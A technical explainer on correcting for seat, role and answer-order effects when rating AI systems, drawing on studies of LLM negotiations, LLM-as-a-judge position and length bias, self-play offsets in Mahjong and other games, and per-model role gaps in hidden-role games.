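| Speaking first, job offer and licence | −0.067 (0.017) | +0.027 (0.018) |
| Speaking first, contractor's price | −0.158 (0.018) | −0.153 (0.021) |
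| Role of side 1, job offer | +0.099 (0.038) | +0.305 (0.039) |
| Role of side 1, licence | −0.249 (0.020) | −0.193 (0.021) |
| Role of side 1, contractor's price | +0.470 (0.019) | +0.365 (0.023) |

Speaking first was a small disadvantage in base mode. With equal models and no role advantage, an offset of −0.109 gives the first speaker 47.3% of the surplus. *MERIT* found an advantage in making the first offer, since prices were lower when the buyer made it. Both results can be right, because a negotiator can speak first without naming a price.

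The roles mattered more. In the contractor scenario, the better role captured 61.5% of the surplus between equal models in base mode. This is an average share, not a win probability, so multiplying 0.470 by 174 doesn't give Elo points. Given the variation the researchers estimated, a side averaging 61.5% would capture more than half the surplus about 80% of the time. An 80% win rate corresponds to 240 Elo points, but a 61.5% win rate corresponds to only 82.

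Zhu and colleagues tested the corrections with cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to nine-tenths of the data and predicts the rest. Including the first-speaker and role terms reduced the average squared error from 0.0397 to 0.0332, or about 16%. The typical error fell from about 20 percentage points of the surplus to 18. They removed both terms together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed, but the sizes of the estimates suggest that the roles accounted for most of the improvement.

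Better predictions of single negotiations don't necessarily mean a better ranking. Every pair in this schedule had both roles and both speaking orders equally often, so most of the seat effects would have cancelled out even without the two terms. The correction would matter more in an unbalanced schedule.

The choice of what to score can also affect the ranking. *GENSTRAT* (2026) rates language models by the chips they win in strategic games, and refitting its data with wins alone produces a ranking with a rank correlation of 0.77 to the original. Shares also omit failed negotiations, which have no surplus to divide. In base mode, between 4% and 21% of a model's negotiations ended without a deal. If one seat made agreement less likely, the estimated offset for shares wouldn't include that disadvantage.

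### An average over one pool

A fitted γ is the average seat effect in a particular pool of contestants under particular conditions. *PieArena* used the same 13 models in both modes, but the software added in pro mode changed the first-speaker effect from −0.109 to −0.039. The pro-mode figure also combines a clear disadvantage in the price negotiation with a slight and uncertain advantage in the other two scenarios, so it would be the wrong correction for either kind of negotiation alone.

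Different games need different offsets because the first-mover advantage varies between them. Plomecka and colleagues list no first-mover advantage in checkers, a small one in chess and a decisive one in Four in a Row. Their overall leaderboard combines ten games, so a single offset γ for all the matches would be too large for some games and far too small for others.

Even within one game, such as chess, the offset can vary with the players' strength. Edmund, in *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, analysed 394,860 games between chess programs. His fitted line puts White's advantage at 19 Elo points when the two programs' ratings average 1945 and at 33 when they average 3280. Glickman found a similar but weaker trend among human players. White won 54.5% of decisive games between average players and 55.4% between players about 350 Elo points stronger, though the uncertainty interval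 for the increase starts at zero.

In contrast, the Stockfish self-play results described earlier show White's expected score falling as the program gets stronger. More draws could lower White's score without reducing its share of decisive games, but Edmund found that White's score also rose with strength. These pools probably differ in more than strength, and an offset estimated from one would be a poor guide to the others. Coulom replied to Edmund that a constant advantage fitted to the user's own data was good enough for testing programs of broadly similar strength.

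Even within one pool, the average depends on how often each pair plays. For the invented models P, Q and R from the discussion of exchangeable models, the seat effect is 0.2 when P plays Q and zero when either plays R. If every pair plays equally often with the seats shared evenly, the fitted γ is about 0.06, which is too small for P against Q and too large for the other two pairs. If P and Q play five times as many games as each of the other pairs, γ rises to about 0.14, although none of the models has changed.

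## Correcting for the order in which a judge sees two answers

A chess model plays different moves with White than with Black, so changing its seat changes the game. But when a judge compares two answers, both are already written, so swapping their order doesn't change either text. Any effect of the order, usually called position bias, therefore comes from the judge.

One offset per judge is the natural starting point. In a game, the first-move advantage can differ between models because some use the first move better than others. A model can't exploit having its answer shown first, so a judge's offset has less reason to depend on which models wrote the answers. Swapping the order of two answers also takes less work than swapping seats in a game, because the evaluator needs a second verdict but no new answers.

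### Asking twice or fitting an offset

Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) described two remedies in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* and tried them on small open models that judged summaries, stories and other texts. They used the probability that the judge would reply "A" rather than "B", instead of its verdict alone.

The first remedy asks about each pair in both orders. Let pᵢⱼ be the judge's probability of preferring answer i when i comes first and j second. The averaged probability for i is

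½ × (pᵢⱼ + 1 − pⱼᵢ)

Suppose the judge gives i a 0.85 probability of winning when i comes first, and gives j a 0.70 probability when j comes first. When i comes second, its probability is therefore 0.30, so its average over the two orders is 0.575 and i is narrowly ahead.

The second remedy asks once and subtracts the judge's usual preference for the slot. If the order is random, answers in the first slot are no better on average than answers in the second, so an unbiased judge should give the first slot an average probability of about 0.5. Liusie and colleagues take the log-odds of the actual average as the judge's offset:

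γ = ln(average p ÷ (1 − average p))

(Their formula has a minus sign because they add the correction instead of subtracting it.) The average was 0.51 for Mistral-7B, which is almost no bias, and 0.78 for Llama2-7B, which gives an offset of 1.27, or 220 Elo points.

If Llama2-7B is the judge in the example, either verdict alone is enough to show a preference for i. A probability of 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73, and subtracting 1.27 leaves 0.47, or a 62% preference for i. In the first slot, j received 0.70, which is less than this judge usually gives that slot, so this verdict also favours i, at 60%. A simpler version of the method subtracts the average probability directly, without converting to log-odds.

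Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, call the offset a "home advantage" and write it as Δ:

probability that the judge prefers i when i comes first = f(sᵢ − sⱼ − Δ)

Here s is an answer's score and f is any increasing function that turns a score difference into a probability. If f is the usual logistic curve, this is the same formula as for games, with Δ = −γ. Fathullah and Gales fit Δ and the scores together by maximum likelihood. As with games, this is safer than a simple average if better answers are shown first more often.

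Asking the judge in both orders doubles the number of calls. To compare every pair among 16 summaries of one article, a judge needs 120 calls in one order or 240 in both. For the 1,056 stories in another dataset, it needs about 557,000 or 1.1 million.

It isn't clear that judging each pair in both orders is worth the extra calls. Liusie and colleagues found that single-order calls with an offset ranked texts about as well as calls in both orders, and often better when the number of comparisons was small. Fathullah and Gales counted how many comparisons a judge needed to reach 90% of its full performance when an algorithm picked the most useful pairs. With Flan-T5 as the judge, averaging both orders reduced that number by 14% to 27%, depending on which quality of the summaries it judged. But each averaged comparison takes two calls, so total calls rose by 45% to 71%, even though the single-order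 runs had no correction for position.

### How much the order changes a leaderboard

Those judges are old and small, but position bias has persisted in newer ones. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) used judges such as Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to score answers that 55 models gave on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' replies. Each judge scored both answers in about 25,000 pairs from 1 to 10 on six criteria, then scored them again with the order reversed.

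Three judges had complete records for both orders. They chose the first answer 61% to 66% of the time and scored it about half a point higher on average. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 30% to 36% of the decisive verdicts.

Noise could also cause a reversal, but it should favour the second slot as often as the first. If a judge chooses the first slot in 63% of its verdicts and reverses itself on 33% of pairs, it must choose the first slot both times in about 30% of pairs and the second slot both times in 3% or 4%. Most reversals therefore reflect a preference for the first slot.

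Kargi and Salinas also built a leaderboard from each order separately and compared both with ratings based on human votes. The average errors of the two leaderboards differed by only about 3 Elo points, probably because most models had answers in both slots, which cancelled much of the bias. But some leading models moved by more than 100 points, so a small average error is little reassurance to a developer who wants to know one model's rating.

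For their main results, they averaged the two score differences. In the version that used only wins, losses and ties, they recorded a tie whenever the judge's preference changed with the order. This rule removes the judge's preference for a slot, but at the reversal rates above it also turns about a third of the decisive verdicts into ties.

### What averaging does to a judge's sensitivity

A less obvious drawback of averaging is that it can make the judge look less sure which answer is better. In the example with answers i and j, the corrected verdicts favoured i with probabilities of 62% and 60%, but the average of the raw probabilities was only 57.5%. The same thing happens in games, where splitting seats evenly understates the gap between unequal players.

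Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how large this effect is. They give each judge its own offset and its own sensitivity, which is how strongly its verdicts respond to a difference in quality:

log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer = sensitivity × (θ_A − θ_B) + γ

Here A's answer comes first. The full model also has terms for the answers' lengths and for whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family.

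Let D be the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. If the evaluator leaves out γ, then for answers of similar quality

fitted sensitivity ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

This holds even if the evaluator balances the two orders or averages over them. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The factor is 1 − D² = 0.36, so the judge appears to have about a third of its true sensitivity.

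Suppose one answer is better by 0.5 in log-odds. An unbiased judge with a sensitivity of 1 would choose it 62% of the time. The biased judge chooses it 93.7% of the time from the first slot and 15.5% from the second, for an average of 54.6%. That average corresponds to log-odds of 0.18, a little over a third of 0.5. The slot nearly decides each verdict, so a modest difference in quality changes few of them.

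A mild bias causes only a small loss. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 61% to 66% of the time loses 5% to 10% of its apparent sensitivity. With a single judge, this shrinks the rating gaps but should rarely change the ranking. The problem is more serious for a panel of judges, because some rating methods give less weight to judges with low sensitivity, and an evaluator may drop those judges.

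Liu and colleagues reanalysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets. In three of them, adding position offsets changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. In one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. Averaging verdicts on the same pair across both orders didn't solve the problem for the most biased judges. In another dataset, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity after averaging was only 54% of its value with a fitted offset.

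They also tested the 1 − D² factor by estimating each judge's offset on 594 questions, then its sensitivity on 198 others, with and without that offset. Among 15 judges with usable results, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99. This shows that the approximation works on real data, but it isn't independent evidence that the judges' true sensitivity is higher. For similar answers in balanced order, the two sensitivity estimates differ by a factor of 1 − D² algebraically, whatever offset is used.

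Human votes are a better check. On MT-Bench, the fit without position offsets ranked claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding the offsets reversed their order, which matched the ranking from 1,689 human votes. But this was one swap among six models, and the error in predicting individual human votes fell by only about 1.5%.

An offset can't correct a judge that ignores the answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first slot in more than 99% of verdicts on matched pairs, and its estimated sensitivity in the held-out test was zero even with the offset. Its verdicts contain almost no information about quality, so an evaluator would be right to drop it.

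If an evaluator has already collected verdicts in both orders, it is better to keep the two verdicts separate and fit an offset to them. Verdicts on the same question aren't independent, just as the two games of a swapped pair aren't. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, 95% intervals that treated all verdicts as independent contained the true value only about 83% of the time. Grouping the verdicts by question raised this to about 95%.

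### Why length is harder to correct than position

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and it seems natural to fit a length term in the same way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this can fail. They give each answer a quality θ and a fixed trait x, such as 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one:

log-odds that the judge prefers a when a comes first = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + γ

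The coefficient c is the judge's bias towards elaborate answers. Suppose an elaborate answer beats a terse one by 0.8 in log-odds after correcting for position. The elaborate answer could be better by 0.8 with no bias, or better by 0.3 with a bias of 0.5. More comparisons can't distinguish these cases, even if they include other answers, because raising every elaborate answer's quality by some amount and lowering c by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

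Position doesn't have this problem because the evaluator can change it without changing the answer. If answer a wins more often from the first slot than from the second against the same opponent, its quality can't explain the difference. The data therefore determine γ separately, but they determine only the sum of an answer's quality and its length bonus.

Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on 48 sets of real verdicts. Every value of c fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Writing the same content at two lengths solves this problem because the same quality then appears with two values of x. With these paired versions, the best value of c fitted much better than the alternatives, by 172.7 units of log-likelihood. Swapping the order similarly puts the same quality in both positions, and it requires no rewriting.

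Their result applies when every answer has its own quality. Liu and colleagues can estimate a length term because they give each model a single strength across many answers of different lengths. But they must assume that a model's longer answers aren't also its better ones. Estimating a position offset doesn't require that assumption if the order is random.

Without paired versions, a length correction has to assume in advance that quality and elaboration are unrelated. When this was true by design, the correction raised top-k recall, the share of the truly best answers that end up at the top of the ranking, by 0.20 to 0.32 for five biased but competent judges. As quality and elaboration become more closely related, the gain shrinks and eventually turns into a loss. Xu and colleagues suggest checking against ten or more trusted labels before turning the correction on.

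Correcting a judge that has no bias can also make the results worse. With a simulated judge of this kind, top-k recall fell from 0.86 to 0.79 when the correction was applied. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to estimating a coefficient that should have been zero. Their model included both a length term and a position term, so the seven-point drop doesn't measure the effect of a position offset alone. The length term is the more likely cause, because the data can't determine it, while an error in the position offset mostly cancels when both orders are equally common.

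Like a seat offset in games, a position offset can be estimated only if the order varies. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove the exact condition in *DIAL*: the comparisons must connect all the models and include at least one loop around which the order effects don't cancel, such as one pair compared in both orders. The condition fails if an evaluator compares new models only with one baseline and always puts the baseline second.

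Swapping the order in a few comparisons can be enough to correct for it. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges in both orders, then simulated an evaluation with five order-sensitive judges and only 5% of the comparisons swapped. A fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while fits with an offset for each judge remained stable. Still, if the evaluator can choose the order, randomizing it gives a more precise offset.

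### When one offset isn't enough

A single offset doesn't suit all judges. Xu and colleagues estimated offsets of +0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, +1.08 for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B and −1.30 for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Given two equally good answers, these judges would pick the first answer 59%, 75% and 21% of the time, respectively. The three offsets average 0.04, so an evaluator who pooled the judges could wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter.

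Katoch and colleagues found a similar spread on MT-Bench. Their average offset was −0.165, which slightly favours the second answer, but the standard deviation across judges was 0.337, about twice the size of the average. If the offsets follow a bell curve, roughly three judges in ten favour the first answer. But they say GPT-4 made the comparisons, so it is unclear who the separate judges are.

There is less direct evidence on whether one judge's offset changes with the task. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which order sensitivity varied with the judge, the task and how close the answers were, but they still use a constant offset for each judge. Kargi and Salinas report that Qwen3-32B reversed 46.8% of its preferences on a collection of French conversations, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses and well above the 30% to 36% for the three judges on LMArena. The judge, the language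 or the questions could explain the difference, but it is still a reason to re-estimate the offset on a new task.

A constant offset produces more reversals when two answers are close in quality, so finding more of them there doesn't show that the offset varies. With an offset of 0.5 in log-odds, a judge picks one of two equal answers 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. If one answer is better by 3, the judge picks it 97% of the time when it comes first and 92% when it comes second.

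The scores in Kargi and Salinas's study show how easily this can happen. When two of the strongest models were compared, the typical gap between their scores was about 0.6 points, only slightly more than the half-point bonus for appearing first. The gap was about 1.5 points when one of the strongest was compared with one of the weakest.

An evaluator can test whether the offset changes with closeness by fitting one offset to close pairs and another to lopsided pairs, then checking whether they differ by more than chance would explain. The same comparison works for coding and writing questions, or for two languages. If the offsets differ, each group needs its own. If the groups are too small to estimate separately, it is safer to show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results. When the two answers are equally good, averaging cancels the judge's preference for a slot, however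 large it is for that pair.

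## Applying an offset from self-play to different AI systems

Swapping seats in a game requires new matches, unlike swapping the order of two answers shown to a judge, and some of the models may be slow, expensive or no longer available. Self-play avoids this problem because one cheap system can play itself for as many games as the evaluator wants. Any difference between the seats' results beyond chance is a seat effect. KataGo's estimates of fair komi come from this kind of play.

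Self-play measures only one system's seat gap, but a match between different systems involves two. If one system has a gap of 0.6 and another has a gap of 0.2, self-play by the first gives an offset of 0.6, but the right offset for their match is the average, 0.4. Applying an offset from one system's self-play to a match with another is safe only if the two systems are close to exchangeable.

### Self-play results differ between systems

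An offset estimated from one AI system's self-play can be far off for another. Richoux (2024), in *Injecting Combinatorial Optimization into MCTS*, had six programs each play 100 games against themselves at boop., a two-player board game. The first player won 47 games when a plain search program played itself and 60 with a simple scoring rule, but only 7 with Richoux's most elaborate program. Each count has a standard error of about 5 at most, so chance can't explain the 7. Richoux attributes it to the elaborate program defending better than it attacks, which suits the second player.

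Richoux also played the elaborate program against simpler versions of itself with the seats shared evenly, so the right offset for those matches can be estimated from their results. Against one version, the elaborate program won 31 of 50 games moving first and 46 of 50 moving second, which gives a seat offset of −0.98 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.30. Its own self-play gives −2.59, which is far too large a correction. Averaging the self-play offsets of both programs gives −1.37, which is within the match estimate's margin of error. For a second simpler version, the average is again −1.37 and the match gives −1.25, though with a standard error of 0.54. If both systems can play themselves, averaging their offsets is therefore a better guess than using the offset of only one.

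Language models differ just as much in some games. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) ran self-play with ten models, most of them small. In its Werewolf game, the werewolves won 37% of 60 games when GPT-5-mini played every part and 90% when Gemma3-12B did. In Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage the other players' missions, the spies won between 15% and 100% of games, depending on the model. But in Chameleon, a word game with one uninformed player, the same side won at least 90% of games with every model, so an offset borrowed from another model would at least have the right sign.

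GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models, compared with 37% in self-play. The other models were weaker villagers, so the increase doesn't measure a change in the seat effect alone. To separate the seat effect from the difference in skill, an evaluator would also need the results with GPT-5-mini as the villagers.

The first player's advantage can also differ between programs and people. *Learning to Play 7 Wonders Duel Without Human Supervision* (Paolini, Moreschini and colleagues, 2024) reports training a program to expert level at a two-player card game. The first player won 66.8% of 10,000 self-play games, but 55.7% of 605 games between people. The paper also tested a komi in coins, and each coin changed the first player's win rate in self-play by about 2.7 percentage points. At that rate, an even game would need about six coins for the program but only about two for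 people. Some of the difference may come from skill gaps between the human players, which pull the first player's win rate towards 50%.

A large number of self-play games can also be misleading. In *A New Challenge* (Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat, 2020), a program played itself 10,000 times at Tetris Link, a board game based on the video game, and the first player won about 72% of the games. The usual formula gives a standard error of less than half a percentage point, but the program played so predictably that there were only seven distinct games among the 10,000. A variant that kept changing its priorities produced 10,000 distinct games, and the first player won 47% of them.

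### The Mahjong test

The most direct test of applying a self-play offset to other systems comes from four-player Mahjong. In *Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to make single games fair, because online players rarely stay at one table long enough to rotate through the seats. They had the program that won a 2022 Mahjong AI competition play itself 557,056 times, with a new random deal each time.

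| Seat | Win rate | Average score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.19% | +1.0 | pays 1.0 |
| 2 | 25.21% | +0.4 | pays 0.4 |
| 3 | 23.85% | −0.3 | receives 0.3 |
| 4 | 22.45% | −1.1 | receives 1.1 |

The payments reverse the average scores. The win rates add up to 97.7%, presumably because nobody won the remaining games. Each win rate has a 95% margin of error of 0.11 percentage points, so the seat effect is real for this program.

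Wang and colleagues then took the top four programs from the competition, which should include the champion. To get a reference ranking, they ran 1,024 rounds, or 24,576 matches. In each round, the programs played one deal in all 24 seating orders, so the reference needs no correction for seat advantage.

For the test, the four programs stayed in fixed seats and played each new deal once. Wang and colleagues added the payments to the average scores afterwards, so the payments couldn't affect how the programs played. The seats below are deduced from the payment each program made or received.

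| Program | Seat | Fixed-seat score | After payment | Reference | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.323 | 2.323 | 0.835 | +2.488 | +1.488 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.048 | −0.448 | 0.215 | −0.263 | −0.663 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.705 | −0.605 | −0.422 | −1.283 | −0.183 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.570 | −1.270 | −0.627 | −0.943 | −0.643 |

Adding the payments corrected the order of programs 3 and 4, and the ranking then matched the reference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the payments are necessary for ranking programs that don't change seats.

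The scores are less encouraging. Program 1 still scored 2.323, nearly three times its reference score, and led program 2 by 2.77 points instead of 0.62. Program 2's error more than doubled because its score was already too low, despite its supposedly advantageous seat, and the offset lowered it further. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, fell by about 40%, from 1.48 to 0.88.

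Getting the ranking right was also a fairly easy test, since only one pair was out of order, by 0.135 points. Offsets a fifth as large would have fixed it, but offsets 11% larger would have put program 3 above program 2 and made the ranking wrong again.

### What chance could explain

It is hard to tell whether the remaining errors are due to chance, because the main text gives neither the number of fixed-seat games nor any standard errors. The detailed data are in a supplement.

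The scoring rules put a lower limit on the noise. In the smallest possible win, the winner gains 32 points, the player who discarded the winning tile loses 16 and the other two lose 8 each. A player's score therefore has a standard deviation of at least 18.5 points per game, which is large compared with payments of about one point. If the fixed-seat run had 1,000 games, the standard error of each average score would be at least 0.6, and chance could account for much of program 1's excess of 1.5 points. If it had as many games as the reference, the minimum standard error would be 0.12, and chance would be an unlikely explanation even if the true standard deviation were twice 18.5 points.

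The reference is also somewhat noisy. Programs 3 and 4 are only 0.205 points apart in it, and that difference would have a standard error of at least 0.19 if the 24,576 matches were independent. Replaying each deal in every order should reduce the standard error, but without a reported figure, it isn't certain that program 3 is better than program 4.

If the excess isn't chance, program 1 may gain more from the first seat than the champion did on average in self-play. The excess could also come from program 1's neighbours. The seats were fixed, so program 1 always played straight after program 3 and may have benefited from program 3's discards. A seat offset can't correct for the effect of neighbours.

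Wang and colleagues repeated the test with four seating orders drawn at random from the 24. The corrected ranking matched the reference in three of them, and in the fourth, two programs with very close scores swapped places. They take this as evidence that the payments are robust, which is fair when the programs' scores are clearly separated. But the main text doesn't give the rankings before correction in these repeats, so it isn't clear how much the payments helped.

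The reference matches could have tested the payments more directly. Averaging each seat's scores over all 24 seating orders gives that seat's value for these four programs. If the averages were close to 1.0, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.1, the self-play offset would transfer to this pool. The main text doesn't report them. They would also be less precise than the total of 24,576 matches suggests, because each seat gets the same tiles every time the programs replay a deal.

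### Random players as a baseline for UNO

Borrowing an offset from much weaker players can be reasonable if the question is narrow enough. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* seated each language model second in two-player games against an opponent that chose cards at random. It compared the model's win rate with 48.96%, the rate at which a random player won from the second seat against another random player in 10,000 games.

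| Model | Games | Win rate from the second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 10,000 | 52.10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7,000 | 51.65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10,000 | 51.44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 50.03% |

This design is sound for testing whether a model plays better than random. Only the player in the second seat changes and the opponent stays the same, so it doesn't matter whether language models and random players have the same seat gap. He et al. also use random play to measure how lopsided a game's rules are.

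One could estimate Mistral's strength over both seats by adding the random players' offset to its result, which would give a win rate of about 53.1% with the seats shared evenly. This estimate assumes that Mistral gains as much from moving first as a random player does, and the study has no games with a model in the first seat to test that assumption.

The tests also overstate significance because they treat the 48.96% baseline as exact. The baseline has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, the same as a model's result over 10,000 games. When both errors are included, Mistral's lead of 3.1 points is still more than four standard errors, but Llama 3.1 8B's lead of 1.1 points falls from 2.1 standard errors to 1.5 and is no longer significant.

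The same problem affects the study's main result, which comes from three-player games. Two rule-based players took the first two seats and a random player took the third. In seat order, the players won 36.38%, 35.00% and 28.62% of games. A language model then replaced the random player, with instructions to help the player in the second seat win. That player's win rate improved significantly only with Llama 3.3 70B, rising to 35.96% over 7,000 games.

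The study reports the size of this baseline as 10,000 games in one place and 100,000 in another. Allowing for error in the baseline raises the p-value from 0.046 to about 0.10 if it had 10,000 games, and to just over 0.05 if it had 100,000. The study also tested eight combinations of model and prompt, so even if none of them helped, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would pass the 5% threshold. The evidence that a model can help a partner is therefore weak, whichever baseline size is correct.

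### Rules balanced by one model

*RuleSmith* (2026) uses self-play to change a game's rules instead of its scores. Its test game has two unequal sides, Empire and Nomads, and 12 adjustable numbers, such as the cost and strength of each unit. A language model plays both sides, and a search program adjusts the numbers until each side wins about half the time. With InternVL3.5-8B as the player, the search found rules under which Empire won 51 of 100 games, and 47.6% of 500 games in a later run.

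Other models then played the game under the same rules. InternVL won 45% of its games as Empire against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. As Nomads, it won 55% and 51% against the same two models, respectively. Each result comes from only 100 games and has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show that the offset failed to transfer.

Because the models swapped sides, the results also separate skill from the seat effect. InternVL won half its games against Flash and 46% against Pro. Empire won 45% of the games in each pairing, 180 of 400 in total, with a standard error of 2.5 points. That is two standard errors below an even split, so the rules may slightly favour Nomads. Empire had won 47.6% of InternVL's 500 self-play games, and the gap between the two rates is less than the standard error of their difference, so there is no sign that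 the seat effect changed when other models took part.

The rules also gave neither side a clear advantage when the models differed greatly in strength. In games between InternVL3.5-8B and the 2B version, Empire won 81% of the time when the 8B model played it and 24% when the 2B model did. These results imply that the 8B model is about 226 Elo points stronger, but the offset for Empire is only 26 points, with a standard error of 30.

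*RuleSmith* also shows what goes wrong if the original games aren't self-play. With the 2B model as Empire and the 8B model as Nomads, the search found rules under which Empire won 47% of games. When the 8B model played both sides under those rules, Empire won 75%. The rules favored Empire to make up for its weaker player, and they still favored Empire when the same model played both sides.

The choice of system for self-play may also matter. Empire won 55.5% of 400 games between a scripted program and the two InternVL models under rules balanced by that program playing itself, and 49% under rules balanced by language models. The difference is about two standard errors.

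The prompts include a strategy guide that recommends a specific action for each unit and tells the model to copy it. Models that follow the same advice will play alike, which makes them closer to exchangeable than models that work out their own strategies. This is a reason to expect the offset to transfer well here, but it might not apply elsewhere.

People didn't get this guide, and the rules were still roughly balanced for them. Empire won 32 of 60 games between four of the study's authors, and 53 of 120 games between people and the two InternVL models. With so few games and players, Empire's true win rate could be several percentage points above or below 50%. *RuleSmith* treats transfer as something to measure for each set of players.

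### Checking a borrowed offset

To check whether a self-play offset applies to different models, an evaluator needs a sample of swapped pairs between those models. The evaluator estimates the offset from those games alone and sees whether it agrees with the self-play offset. More self-play can't replace this check, because it only measures the original system's seat gap more precisely.

Suppose the first seat's estimated value is 60 Elo points in self-play but 10 in the swapped games. With 50 pairs, or 100 games, the swapped estimate has a standard error of about 35 points, so chance could explain the difference. With 200 pairs, the standard error falls to 17 and the difference is almost three standard errors, so the evaluator should drop the self-play offset. If one model moves first in 80% of games, using 60 when the right value is 10 would shift the rating gap by 30 points.

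A few dozen games are enough to catch an error as large as the one in boop. Mahjong needs many more because luck strongly affects each score. Measuring the value of the first seat with a standard error of a quarter of a point would take more than 5,000 games.

If the offset will apply to a whole pool, the sample should include several pairings, since agreement for one pair doesn't guarantee agreement for another. The swapped games also count towards the ratings, so the check adds little work if the evaluator already planned to play those models against each other.

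## When each model has its own seat advantage

Even an offset fitted to the right pool can be wrong for particular models, because it is based on the pool's average seat advantage. An evaluator can account for the differences by giving each model two strengths, one for each seat.

### Two strengths per model

Let aᵢ be model i's strength in the first seat and bᵢ its strength in the second. Every match is then a contest between one model's first-seat strength and the other's second-seat strength:

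log-odds that i beats j when i has the first seat = aᵢ − bⱼ

log-odds that i beats j when j has the first seat = bᵢ − aⱼ

Butler and Whelan describe this as treating a team at home and the same team on the road as "completely separate entities". With one strength per seat, ten models have 20 strengths, 19 of which are free because only differences matter. The single-offset model has ten free parameters for the same pool: nine strengths and the offset.

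Half the sum of the two lines is the difference between the models' average strengths. Half the difference between the lines is the seat offset for that pair:

offset for i and j = ½ × [(aᵢ − bᵢ) + (aⱼ − bⱼ)]

Each expression in round brackets is a seat gap, so the right offset for a pair is the mean of the two models' gaps.

Two models' games against each other can't show which of them has the gap. If the offset between A and B is 0.5, A could have a gap of 1 and B none, or both could have a gap of 0.5. A third model settles the question if all three play each other from both seats. A's gap is then

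offset(A, B) + offset(A, C) − offset(B, C)

If these offsets are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the gap is 1.0 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C.

### How one offset can reverse a ranking

Suppose A has a strength of 0.7 in the first seat and −0.3 in the second, while B has 0.3 in both. When A has the first seat, its log-odds of winning are 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and it wins 59.9% of games. When B has the first seat, A's log-odds are −0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6, and it wins 35.4%. A's log-odds average −0.1 over the two seats, so B is stronger overall by about 17 Elo points.

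Suppose the records contain only games in which A had the first seat, and the evaluator corrects them with the pool's average offset of 0.1. The corrected difference is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so A appears to lead by 52 points. The right offset for this pair is 0.5, the mean of 1.0 and 0, and subtracting it gives −0.1 again.

More games of the same kind make the wrong answer look more certain. After 1,000 of them, A's false lead of 0.3 has a standard error of only 0.065. With an offset of 0.1, even a partly one-sided schedule puts A ahead, as long as A has the first seat in more than about 62% of the games.

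A similar error may explain why one program's score stayed far too high in the Mahjong test, even after the payment for its seat.

### Role gaps in ten language models

In each of six hidden-role games, He and colleagues gave ten language models two ratings each, one for playing the minority side, such as the werewolves, and one for playing the majority. One model played the whole minority side against another playing the whole majority, and every pair also played with the sides swapped. A model's role gap is its minority rating minus its majority rating. This is the same as its seat gap if we call the minority the first seat.

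The role gap exceeded 100 Elo points in 37 of the 60 model-game pairs, and its median size was 190. These figures alone don't rule out using one offset per game, which fails only if the gaps differ between models in the same game. Rules that favour one side give every model a gap in the same direction. In Chameleon, for example, all ten models were rated higher on the minority side, by 52 to 540 points, and random players already had a gap of 200.

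The models' seat gaps differ most in Resistance, where the minority are the spies. Random players do about equally well on both sides, but the models' gaps (rating as the spies minus rating against them) ran from −220 for GPT-5-mini to +447 for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating against the spies (1296) but was only average as the spies (1076). Qwen2.5-3B was also average as the spies (1050) and had the lowest rating against them (603).

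The average gap in Resistance was about 113 points in the spies' favour. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, the two highest-rated models overall, the mean gap is about 100 points against the spies. In a match between these two, a single offset for the pool would therefore correct for a spy advantage of about 113 points when the spies were actually at a disadvantage.

Noise accounts for some of the spread. Each model played 54 games of Resistance, about 27 on each side. At a win rate near 50%, a rating based on that many games has a standard error of 67 Elo points, so the gap between a model's two ratings has a standard error of about 95. Even if no model had a real gap, about three in ten would still appear to have one of more than 100 points. But the ten gaps in Resistance have a standard deviation of 206 points, more than twice what chance should produce. The most extreme gaps are probably exaggerated,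 since lopsided results are noisier than even ones.

Self-play offers a separate test because it involves only a model's own gap. He and colleagues ran 60 self-play games of Resistance with each model. Ranking the models by how often the spies won gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their role gaps in the tournament (rank correlation 0.88). Chance errors in the tournament wouldn't recur in new games, so most of the differences between models must be real.

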